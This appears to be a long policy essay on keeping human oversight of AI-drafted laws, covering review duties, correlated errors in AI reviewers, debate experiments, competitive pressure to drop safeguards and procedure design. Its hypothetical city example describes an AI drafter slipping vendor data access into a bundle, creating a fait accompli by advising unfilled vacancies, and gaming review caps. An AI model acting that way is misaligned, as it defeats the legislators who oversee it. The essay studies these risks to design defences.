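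Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may never rubber-stamp AI rules to such an extreme. They leave open how much human work would be enough. The duty applies to agencies, not Congress, so members can vote for an AI-drafted bill without giving reasons. Judges also work mostly from the written record, which a capable drafter can produce. The 12 minutes would be damning in court, but an agency that didn't record its reviewers' time could submit flawless AI-written reasons.

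AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, published voluntary guidelines in June 2026 for recording the human work itself. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh want one named person to be responsible for each use of a chatbot that could influence a decision. That person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted and which other framings they considered. A colleague checks the record, and work without one is sent back.

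In one example, an official asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion, and it recommends charging drivers. When the official adds a concern for low-income commuters, it recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible, but the first depends on an unstated assumption that "best" means "most efficient". Even a reviewer who isn't a traffic expert can expose such an assumption by changing the question.

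Helming and Marsh warn that a reviewer without the relevant expertise may accept an argument because it sounds convincing, and they advise sending such work to a specialist. That isn't possible if no human specialist can follow the work. Their guidelines are a good defence against one-sided framing by today's chatbots, but they can't make up for a large gap in ability between the reviewer and the proposer.

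### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Another AI system is the obvious candidate to fill in for the missing specialist. It could read the whole insurance reform in minutes, trace the reform's connections to existing law and list objections in plain language.

A second reviewer adds more when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults independently, together they miss only 4 percent, but if they have the same blind spots, they still miss 20 percent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about software, where one AI often writes the code and a related model reviews it.

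*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found such overlap when AI models judged other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same provider, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. An AI reviewer weaker than the drafter might therefore object to some of the drafter's best ideas and miss errors that both make.

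Switching to another company's model may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a more specialised kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated across companies and between the two types. It could not identify the cause. Possibilities include similar training and cases where people themselves disagreed about the right answer.

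A flawed draft can also look sound. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between a sound proposal for a machine-learning experiment and a version with a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws. They favoured specific detail, openness about procedure and conventional methods, even when the flaw lay in those features. AI-drafted bills tend to be detailed and conventional, so an AI reviewer could judge them too favourably. Flaws in real proposals would be even harder to find, because the reviewer would have no sound version for comparison.

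Poor advice can mislead people who would have done better alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two items on which all three people without AI assistance were right and all three with it were wrong. The researchers picked these items as examples, so these items don't show the average effect of assistance.

Before a legislature relies on several AI reviewers, it can measure how often they miss the same faults. Legal staff could plant 100 faults in old bills and count how many each reviewer finds. If the first finds 80 and the second finds only two that the first missed, the second adds little. The test covers only the kinds of fault that people can think of, so it will overstate how well the reviewers find faults.

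It also helps to give the reviewer something to check the draft against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that a reviewer who sees only the code can't compare it with what the code was meant to do. Before drafting starts, legislators could write down what the insurance reform should achieve and whom it must not harm. The House once settled tax provisions in that order.

### Debate in front of a human judge

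An AI reviewer's objections are no use to people who can't tell whether the objections are right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested debate as a solution. Two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. For the insurance reform, one system could argue that poor households would lose cover and the other that they would not. The judge wouldn't have to understand the whole reform if the argument narrowed to one clause and a few figures that anyone could check.

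*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

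Later experiments with human judges have been more encouraging. In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Rahman and colleagues had chosen 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Debate helped both groups, but its advantage over a single adviser was clear only for those who accepted the consensus.

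Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific subjects, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. Because the debate group started lower, comparing final scores is fairer than comparing gains, and the final scores differ by about nine percentage points. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap of about ten points.

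Even so, being right 57.6 percent of the time on questions with two answers is only a little better than chance. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when groups voted and Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident members. Short discussions after the debate did not help. People who were at least 75 percent sure after a debate were right about 74 percent of the time. A legislature could therefore ask members to record their view and their confidence straight after a debate, and look further into any question on which few of them are sure.

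Debate did less for weaker AI judges. Among models without an instilled belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be chance. When seven copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges in a correct minority gave in about twice as often as judges in an incorrect one (16.5 versus 8.6 percent). In panels that mixed models and personas, judges in a correct minority gave in less often (11.1 versus 27.8 percent). So variety among AI judges can help, even if their errors overlap.

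Style also affects the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Rewriting one side's arguments to exploit common biases moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge towards that side and none away from it, so the result fairly indicates what a proposer could achieve by first testing its arguments on simulated legislators, rather than the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

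Debate can protect the drafter's training as well as the final decision. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each mathematics answer, and the main model's accuracy then held up instead of falling. Its best score was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded truly correct answers. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points. Legislative debates would face the same trade-off, and a fault in the insurance reform could easily take more than 150 words to explain.

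All of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, which many policy questions don't have. Whether poor households would lose cover is, at least in principle, a question of fact, but whether that loss is worth a cheaper scheme for everyone else depends on values. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. If both debaters are copies of one model, the side that the model already favours may therefore be argued more persuasively. Debates should settle what a measure would do and leave the members to decide whether it is desirable.

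*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that oversight also succeeds less often as the gap in ability grows. In its estimates, debate succeeds only about 52 percent of the time when the overseen system is 400 points ahead of its overseer on a chess-style rating scale.

### Whether government depends on comparable minds

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. A common liberal view is that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow the reasons for using it. In another tradition, people are not free if they cannot effectively contest those in power, even if they are treated well. Both views assume that people can understand what is going on.

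Legislators can oversee central banks despite a moderate gap in capability. Few could build a bank's economic models, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target. They can also question the bank's governor and eventually choose a different one. These last two checks still work if the bank is secretive about its reasoning. Rost argues that all these checks would fail together with a vastly more capable AI. Legislators couldn't tell whether a good result came from the AI's policy, couldn't judge its answers, and so wouldn't know when to replace it.

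Rost considers an AI with binding but limited authority and assumes that it tries to do its job. Of six requirements for acceptable government, it fails at least four for reasons that better technology alone wouldn't remove:

| Requirement | What goes wrong | Can institutional design fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Each success is a reason to give the AI more to do | Probably, with firm limits that independent reviewers enforce |
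| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Probably, with several systems that check each other |
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow the reasons for decisions | No, it needs new theory |
| Freedom from domination | People can't effectively contest a far more capable agent | No, it needs new theory |

Rost thinks technical progress could resolve the other two, accountability and the ability to correct or shut down the AI, though the second is uncertain.

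An AI that only drafts policy is a milder case because people still vote on everything it proposes, but that difference shrinks if the voters can't evaluate the drafts. Rost describes another instance of the small-steps problem, in which legislatures hand over one more subject after each success, with every step properly authorised. A fixed limit on the AI's role would help with this even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

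The argument may overstate how much citizens understand now. Most voters can't assess a central bank's models. They rely on rival economists who can, and who will complain loudly if something looks wrong. The important questions may be whether the proposer has critics of comparable ability and whether ordinary people can judge between them. AI debaters might serve as those critics if their blind spots differ enough and people can judge their arguments better than the experiments so far suggest.

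Rost suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results. Flood payments would qualify, because auditors can check who was paid. A new way of appointing judges would not, because its effects might take twenty years to show, and by then judges appointed under it would be deciding any legal challenge to it.

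## Competitive pressure to drop the safeguards

When a legislature rejects the flood insurance reform because nobody can explain it, it also gives up any benefits the reform would have brought. If a neighbouring country adopts the same reform within a week and insurers start moving there, members will wonder whether they can keep being so careful.

### A game between two governments

Suppose two governments compete for investment, and each can keep or drop its safeguards on AI-drafted law. The first number in each cell is what government A gets, and the second is what B gets:

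| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by dropping its safeguards. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its own, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops them. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both drop their safeguards and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping them.

These payoffs leave out the errors that reviewers would have caught. Suppose such errors lower the payoff of a government that drops its safeguards by e on average. It then gets 4 − e if the other government keeps its safeguards and 2 − e if the other drops them too. If e is above 1, dropping the safeguards is worse than keeping them, whatever the other government does. With e = 1.5, for example, a government that drops its safeguards alone gets 2.5 instead of 3. Both governments then keep their safeguards out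 of self-interest and don't need a treaty.

But officials respond to the errors they expect to answer for. If the harm from a bad insurance law takes six years to appear, and officials give it half weight because they will probably have left office by then, they treat an e of 1.5 as 0.75. Both governments then drop their safeguards and end up with 0.5 each. Officials can just as easily ignore harm that falls mainly on people abroad. A more capable drafter may make this worse, because any harm it does is harder to trace to a particular law.

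### Which safeguard is likely to go first

The safeguards impose their burdens at different times, which suggests an order in which governments would drop them. This is an inference from incentives, and governments may not follow it.

Suppose a cooling-off period and a sunset clause each impose a burden of 1.2 and each prevent an expected harm of 2 that would come years later. Both are worth having. Officials who give later effects half weight want to drop the cooling-off period, because its burden of 1.2 is immediate and they value its benefit at only 1. They accept the sunset clause, because its burden doesn't arrive until the renewal vote in five years and they count it as only 0.6 today, less than the benefit of 1. When the renewal falls due, a proper review imposes the full 1.2 at once and its benefits are still in the future, so the same officials would rather renew without one.

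Itemized votes also take time from the start, but they take hours of members' attention, whereas a cooling-off period takes weeks, so dropping them gains a little less. A cumulative-effect review costs only some salaries until it blocks a measure that ministers want. Keeping the review then means giving up the whole value of the measure.

| Safeguard | When the cost falls | How a government would probably drop it |
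|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | At once, on every measure | Declare measures urgent |
| Itemized votes | At every vote | Put the items back together |
| Sunset clause | Years later | Renew in bulk |
| Cumulative-effect review | When it blocks something | Raise the threshold or cut the office |

The cooling-off period is probably the first safeguard to be dropped, because AI drafting makes it more conspicuous to anyone looking for delays to remove. Suppose a law used to take 12 months to draft, followed by a one-month wait before the vote. If AI cuts the drafting to one month, the same wait grows from a thirteenth of the total time to half of it.

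### Gemini at the Transportation Department

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department was planning to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Complex rules can take years, but Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." Another department official told a conference that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down.

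The target covered only the time before White House review, so it did not change the public comment period. But the department was also losing people who could check a draft. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a rule. One employee understood that staff would proofread. Another thought the sample document Gemini produced lacked the text of the regulation itself.

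The plan may have been partly for show. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be ahead of the rest of the government, and one called it "very much a marketing thing", although the department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule. But other agencies have started using similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* mentions one at the Treasury that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the housing department and the consumer finance bureau use a tool called SweetREX. The Center worries that the rules for buying software favour quick deals over transparency.

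Three months after the ProPublica report, the U.S. Department of Transportation adopted a rule that slows rulemaking down. The rule, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), says the public should generally have at least 30 days to comment on an ordinary proposal and typically 60 on a significant one. For a rule that would cost the economy $500 million or more a year, the minimum is 90 days. Issuing substantive rules without public comment "must be the exception". The department expects any delay to be minimal and thinks better rules will make up for it.

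The department had proposed the procedures in May 2025, months before the Gemini demonstration, and they don't mention AI, so they were not a retreat from the Gemini plan. The two policies are compatible, since Gemini could write a draft in 20 minutes and the public could then have 60 days to read it. Other offices inside the department have much less time and should normally comment on a draft within seven days.

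The procedures have two weak points. The secretary or the department's regulatory reform officer can waive the extra steps required for costly rules. Those steps also depend on a rule's costs, regardless of its benefits, so a repeal that saves companies money would not normally trigger them. The department says that rules imposing the greatest costs deserve the most procedure.

That choice has organised supporters. NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, described the rule as restoring transparency and public input. Airlines and manufacturers have good reason to defend a waiting period before a costly new rule, but less reason to defend one before a repeal. The people a rule protects may not know that its repeal is coming. A safeguard that covers new burdens but not repeals may therefore last longer under pressure, but it also lets a proposer repeal rules quickly.

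The comment periods have remained in place so far. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* includes five aviation proposals from August and September 2026 that gave the public 30 to 61 days to comment. The list doesn't show whether AI wrote any of them, and it covers only rules for which the agency published a proposal.

### Rules without public comment

American agencies were skipping public comment long before AI could draft a rule. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that agencies published no proposal for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules between 2003 and 2010. Major rules include those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The GAO examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 52 agencies.

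Much of this was legitimate. Officials said that Congress had sometimes required or allowed them to skip the proposal or had set a tight deadline, and that many of the smaller rules were routine. The Hill's *Study* adds that the share of major rules issued without a proposal rose from 26 percent in 2008 to 40 percent in 2009, and the financial crisis is a likely reason. None of these explanations involves a foreign rival, so an exception can grow to cover a third of important rules without international competition.

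In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful without public comment, wherever the law's "good cause" exception allowed it. The Transportation Department has done so at least once. In March 2026, two House members urged it to withdraw a final rule that eliminated decades-old civil rights regulations without notice and comment (Simon and Carson, 2026). Less than two months later, the department said that skipping comment must be the exception.

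### Whether courts make errors costly enough

For an American agency, e might be above 1 partly because courts can strike down a poorly reasoned rule. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that relying too heavily on AI could therefore defeat an agency's own goals. By July, Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, was reporting mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

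The threat of losing in court may still be too weak to deter haste. Suppose a careful rule takes 18 months and a hasty one takes six. If a court strikes down the hasty rule a year after it takes effect, and the agency then spends 18 months on a careful replacement, it has a lasting rule only after 36 months. If the chance of losing in court is p, the hasty route takes an average of 6 + 30p months to produce a lasting rule. That is slower than the careful route only if p is above 40 percent.

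An agency can keep p below that by issuing more rules than its opponents can afford to challenge. If they can afford to challenge only half of its rules and win half of those cases, p is 25 percent. The hasty rule is also in force for a year before the court acts. Companies may have reorganised around it by then, which makes the old rule harder to restore. Courts would deter haste more if they suspended suspect rules early in a case.

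### Urgent proposals in the European Union

With few exceptions, only the European Commission can propose EU laws. Its internal rules require it to assess a major proposal's effects and consult the public first, but allow exceptions in urgent cases. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found that the Commission had misused the exceptions for urgent cases. *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* covers proposals on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farming.

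The first of these was an "omnibus", a package that amends several laws together. The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on it. For the farming proposal, the Commission published its supporting evidence only after the law had passed. The reasons for urgency included farmers' protests, geopolitical change and the leadership's priorities. Anjinho concluded that under such a broad interpretation, any situation could count as urgent if the Commission's leaders said so.

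In April 2026 the Commission listed the factors it would consider in future, including a "political context" that creates a need for urgent action, which hardly limits it. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June but warned that urgent lawmaking could still become the norm. The Commission did promise to record and explain exceptions and to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal, but a law that passes in two months would be in force before that deadline.

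Competition was part of the European Commission's case for its wider reform of lawmaking. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the reform "a critical contribution to bolster our competitiveness" (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's factsheet on the plan, *A simpler, clearer & better enforced EU rulebook* (2026), promises expiry dates and regular reviews, alongside requirements for urgent procedures. That fits the inference that governments give up waiting time more readily than sunset clauses. But the factsheet also promises impact assessments for more proposals, which would slow lawmaking immediately. Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) is more pessimistic, and contrasts the plan with earlier reforms that had steadily tightened the requirements for evidence and consultation.

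The proposals came from human officials, and Parliament and the member states could still amend them. The missing evidence would have been a bigger problem for ratifiers who could only vote yes or no. AI could help with part of this problem by writing an impact assessment over a weekend. But farmers and charities would still need time to read it, and having an assessment to publish would make it easier for the Commission to claim that it had done its duty.

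### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Competitive pressure and safety both favored less human approval in Anthropic's coding agent. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic replaced human approval of individual actions with an automated check as the default for new sessions on most of its plans, after the tests in which people had approved most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes. It also found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in automatic mode.

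Both comparisons are observational. Teams that switched early may already have been more productive, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. The harm was also graded by an AI model. Still, the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested, and the old prompts were probably not much safer than they looked. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks off. OpenAI's Codex, a rival agent, also offers an automatic review mode, so a company that insisted on manual approval would probably have lost customers.

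The old prompts caught so few errors that dropping them did little harm, and the replacement caught more. A legislature could face a similar choice if an AI reviewer found more faults in an afternoon than its members found in a month, and it should then use the reviewer. But a vote also settles whether people want a measure, which a check for dangerous commands can't do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems, and most laws are more like those changes than like routine commands.

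The change also moved human approval to a later stage. Engineers at Adobe, one of Anthropic's customers, now review finished code changes, approving a whole package where they might once have approved each step. This is worthwhile if they read the package carefully, but it gives the agent more freedom over what goes into it.

### How much speed is worth

The two-government game assumes that faster lawmaking is an advantage. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

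If they are right, the 4 in the game may be too high. Suppose drafting a law with AI takes one month, the waiting period lasts one month, and putting the law into practice takes 24 months because agencies have to hire staff and companies have to change their systems. Dropping the wait puts the law into full effect after 25 months instead of 26. A gain of 4 percent would seldom justify much extra risk, and investors may prefer stable laws anyway.

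The argument is weaker for repeals, which often need no new staff, and for services that AI already runs. If software decides flood claims, a new eligibility rule can apply to every claim the next morning, so a month's wait would account for nearly all of the delay. Mistakes also spread fastest in these cases. Institutions may set the pace for now, but governments remove some of that natural delay with each function they automate.

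Leaders may also respond to a race that is mostly imaginary. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, quotes the US government's July 2025 AI plan as a "roadmap to victory" in the AI race. But much of the pressure in the American and European cases was domestic. A minister who wants a law in place before an election will want to skip the wait whatever other countries do, so a treaty with them would not help.

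### Emergency exemptions that lapse

Some measures can't wait, and a legislature would abandon a rule that delayed relief during a flood. It therefore needs an exemption for urgent measures that is hard to use for anything else. The groups that complained to Anjinho wanted to limit urgency to clear cases such as natural disasters and public health emergencies. Anjinho recommended recording who asked for each exemption, on what grounds, and who granted it. Recording who granted it matters because the commissioner who grants exemptions can also be in charge of the proposal that needs one.

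In California, the legislature can skip the 72-hour wait only if the governor has declared an emergency and says that the bill requires skipping it, and two thirds of the members of the chamber then agree. When an AI drafts the bill, a legislature should also require evidence of the emergency from a source other than that AI. Otherwise, the same system could draft a flood bill and produce the forecast used to justify voting before members have had time to read it.

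An exempted measure should also expire soon, say after 90 days, unless the legislature passes it again through the full procedure. If a measure is worth one unit a month to its proposer and would normally last ten years, a false emergency that avoids review for good is worth up to 120 units, while one that avoids it for 90 days is worth about 3. The exemption should not cover steps that people can't undo in that time, such as dismissing caseworkers, because their effects would outlast the measure.

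Extensions need a limit too. South Africa's constitution lets a state of emergency last 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A simple majority of members can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60 percent. A legislature could similarly require a larger majority for the next exemption if more than one in twenty measures had skipped the wait in the past year. That would stop the slow growth in exemptions seen in the United States, where they came to cover a third of major rules.

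### Entrenching the safeguards

A government can easily drop safeguards it made for itself. The Transportation Department repealed its procedures in 2021, partly because they could slow important work, and restored them five years later after receiving 18 public comments. The next administration could repeal them again. The Commission has said that its rules on preparing legislation are not legally binding.

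California's 72-hour rule is in the state constitution, so the legislators who disliked it could not repeal it, but they found ways to start the clock early, as the 2022 weekend publication showed. Entrenchment protects a rule from repeal but doesn't make anyone follow its purpose, so the constitution should also specify the consequence for a law that breaks the rule. Courts should have to refuse to apply such a law, as with Italy's law on olive oil labels.

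Entrenchment doesn't solve the game between governments. If A's constitution prevents it from dropping its safeguards and B drops its own, A gets 1 when it could have had 2 by following B. But if errors reduce the payoff from following B by 1.5, A would get only 0.5 that way, so the constitution leaves it better off. Entrenchment is therefore most useful when errors do serious harm but officials underestimate it. It leaves a government worse off if the safeguard's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

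In twenty years, reviewers might need less time because they have better tools, or more time because the AI drafter is more capable. Since nobody can be sure which, a constitution should fix as little as possible. It could require a wait, set a short minimum and name who can waive it, while ordinary law sets the actual length.

### Reciprocal agreements and market access

Two governments that face the same choice every year can each promise to keep the safeguards as long as the other does. A government that breaks the promise gains 1 a year until the other notices and drops its own safeguards for good. After that, the government that cheated gets 2 a year instead of 3. Let δ be the weight a government gives to each year compared with the one before, and k the number of years before the other government notices. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it if δ^k is at least ½. With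 δ = 0.8, the agreement holds if the other government notices within three years (0.8³ is about 0.51), but fails if it takes four (0.8⁴ is about 0.41).

An agreement between governments should start with the safeguards that are easiest to check. The cooling-off period is the easiest, because anyone can compare the date a bill's final text appeared with the date of the vote. It is also probably the first safeguard that governments would drop. Anyone can also see whether members voted on the bill's parts separately. A cumulative-effect review is much harder to check, because a foreign government would have to judge the figures in the ledger.

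There are precedents for international agreements that slow rulemaking. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to notify one another of many draft technical rules and allow time for comments, normally at least 60 days, except when a problem is urgent. Governments accept the delay partly because their own exporters benefit when other countries wait. The EU's standstill for technical rules rests on a similar bargain. An agreement on AI-drafted law in general would be harder to start, because few exporters have a stake in other countries' laws on matters such as police powers.

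A market-access condition relies on a penalty instead of a promise. If A keeps its safeguards and restricts B's access to A's market for lacking them, B's payoff from dropping its own falls from 4 to 4 − m, where m is B's loss from the restriction. B is then better off keeping its safeguards if m is above 1. But if both governments have already dropped their safeguards, neither is imposing the condition, and the first to restore them would reduce its own payoff from 2 to 1. The condition therefore helps to keep safeguards in place but is much less useful for restoring them.

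An airline's access to foreign markets can already depend on how its home country regulates aviation. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023. Countries could set a similar condition for AI-drafted law, for example by recognising another country's product safety rules only if they had gone through a public waiting period and a separate vote.

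Such conditions can become an excuse for protecting local companies, so an independent body should judge who meets them. They work best against countries that depend on someone else's market. Mexico's legislature acted because the country's airlines badly needed American routes. If the United States or the EU dropped its own safeguards, few countries could bear the economic loss of shutting it out.

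## Combining the safeguards in one procedure

A government that resists pressure to drop its safeguards still has to apply them all to the same drafts, with the same few reviewers. Some of the safeguards then conflict with each other.

### Where the safeguards conflict

Itemized votes make it easier to pass a large change in small steps. Suppose a draft cuts a city's staffed counter hours by 30 percent, in thirty clauses that each remove 1 percent. Members who vote clause by clause may approve them all because each cut seems trivial.

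Looking ahead protects voters less than the example of the three regions suggested, where North might hesitate over the first plan if it expected the third. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) model an agenda setter who makes one proposal after another and adapts each to the result of the last vote. The voters look ahead, and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals. On issues such as how to divide a budget, the setter still gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting policy. A legislature can remove much of the setter's freedom to adapt by closing the list of items before the first vote.

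A cumulative-effect review would show the combined effect of the thirty cuts, but voting on the total would bundle them again. A final vote on the items that passed individually, like the one on the reassembled flood bill, resolves most of this conflict. If the total fails, the members decide which items to remove, and the drafter has no say.

Long waiting periods leave reviewers little time to see how a measure with a short sunset works in practice. Suppose a measure expires 12 months after the vote but takes effect only after four. Its renewal needs another four-month wait, plus a month for reviewers to write their assessment. That leaves only three months of experience on which to judge the measure. If the 12 months start when the measure takes effect, reviewers have seven.

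Sunset clauses create a growing number of renewals, and reordering the procedure does not help with this. A legislature has to choose between fewer sunset clauses, fewer new measures and shallower reviews.

### A city with 600 provisions

In an invented example, an AI system drafts 600 provisions to reorganize a city's services. The city council's review office has three staff, who can each spare 400 hours a year for AI-drafted measures. They sort the provisions by how much harm each could do and how hard it would be to undo, and group those that only work together.

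| Provisions | Number | Groups | Hours per group | Wait | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, hard to undo | 24 | 10 | 40 | 90 days | Tested exit plan |
| High stakes, easy to undo | 60 | 25 | 16 | 30 days | Expiry after three years |
| Low stakes, hard to undo | 36 | 18 | 10 | 60 days | Written exit plan |
| Low stakes, easy to undo | 480 | None | None | 14 days | Random audits |

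An expiry date does little for a measure that nobody can undo, so the short sunsets go to the provisions that are easy to undo and the longest waits to those that are not. That largely avoids the conflict between them. The office also enters the predicted effect of every provision in the ledger, including the minor ones. The council then votes on each of the 53 groups, on the list of minor provisions and on the combined effect. That makes 55 votes instead of 600. (Urgent provisions would use an emergency exemption that lapses.)

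### A cap on volume

Sorting takes 15 minutes per provision, or 150 hours in total, and reviewing the groups takes 980 hours. Together, these two steps take about 1.9 hours per provision. The audits and the review of combined effects add 300 hours, which the example treats as fixed. The package therefore needs 1,430 hours, but the office has 1,200.

After the fixed 300 hours, the office has 900 left, enough for about 480 provisions a year. But the expiring groups come up for renewal three years later. At 16 hours each, the 25 groups in this package would need 400 hours, which adds two thirds of an hour per provision and lowers the sustainable cap to about 350 provisions a year. If the council accepted 480 a year, renewals in the fourth year would leave time for only about 310 new ones. Even that holds only if the council renews each measure once and then makes it permanent.

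The drafter could get around a cap of 350 provisions by writing longer ones. It would be better to cap reviewers' total hours and subtract each draft's expected review time from that total. A provision that needs 40 hours would then use as much of the total as about twenty average ones, which gives the drafter a reason to write text that people can check.

Without a cap, reviewers are likely to keep approving drafts but read them less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set out to double its developers' output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but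 silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so the lighter review may have been adequate. But He and colleagues caution that many kinds of defect don't lead to reversals, and a bad law is usually harder to spot than a broken program. They recommend planning review capacity as carefully as writing capacity, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

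AI reviewers might raise the cap but may not remove the need for one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed programmers and found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of AI-driven volume. The causation is unclear, since people with too much to review may be more likely to use AI.

### A bundle, a fait accompli and a run of small steps

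Suppose one of the 600 provisions extends clinics' evening hours and gives the drafting system's vendor access to appointment records. The office splits this bundle when it sorts the package, because clinics can stay open late without sharing records. It classes the access clause as high stakes and hard to undo, since nobody can take back data that a company has copied. The clause would be more likely to get through as a separate provision that looked like a routine update to a software contract, because the office might then class it as minor.

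Another provision would close the benefits phone line. During the wait before the vote, the AI system advises managers to leave vacancies on the line unfilled. An inspector can catch this fait accompli by comparing staffing on the day of the vote with staffing on the day of publication. But if the advice began before publication, staffing may already have fallen by then, so the comparison should start from the day the council commissioned the draft.

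The thirty cuts to counter hours are among the 480 minor provisions. Random audits of 45 of these provisions have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the cuts, but the auditor would correctly find that a 1 percent cut is minor. The ledger catches the series because it shows a total loss of 30 percent, which exceeds a threshold of, say, 20 percent. It would miss a series of nineteen such cuts, or any number of cuts to something it doesn't count, such as the time staff have for each visitor.

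### Who sorts the provisions

Four fifths of the package gets only a 15-minute look unless an auditor picks it. Whoever decides that a provision is minor can therefore undo most of the other safeguards.

Many local councils already sort their business this way, putting uncontroversial items on a "consent calendar" and deciding them all at once (Institute for Local Government, *The Concept of a "Consent Calendar"*). Under *Consent Calendar* in the Medford Municipal Code, the city manager chooses the routine items, but the mayor or any councilmember can remove an item. The rest pass in a single vote without debate if every councilmember present agrees.

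A governing body can narrow the right to remove items from a consent agenda. In Lawrence, Kansas, commissioners ended the public's right to pull most items, and that change was itself on the consent agenda, according to The Lawrence Times' *Public can no longer pull most items from Lawrence City Commission consent*. Los Gatos, California, also restricted the right to councilmembers, to make meetings more efficient. San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley city limits public input at meetings* quotes Matthew Hudes, a councilmember who voted no, who worried that items would be "bundled and hidden". In both towns a single elected member can still pull an item, so the public's exclusion mainly means fewer readers checking the agenda. But someone who uses a service is often the most likely to notice what a provision does.

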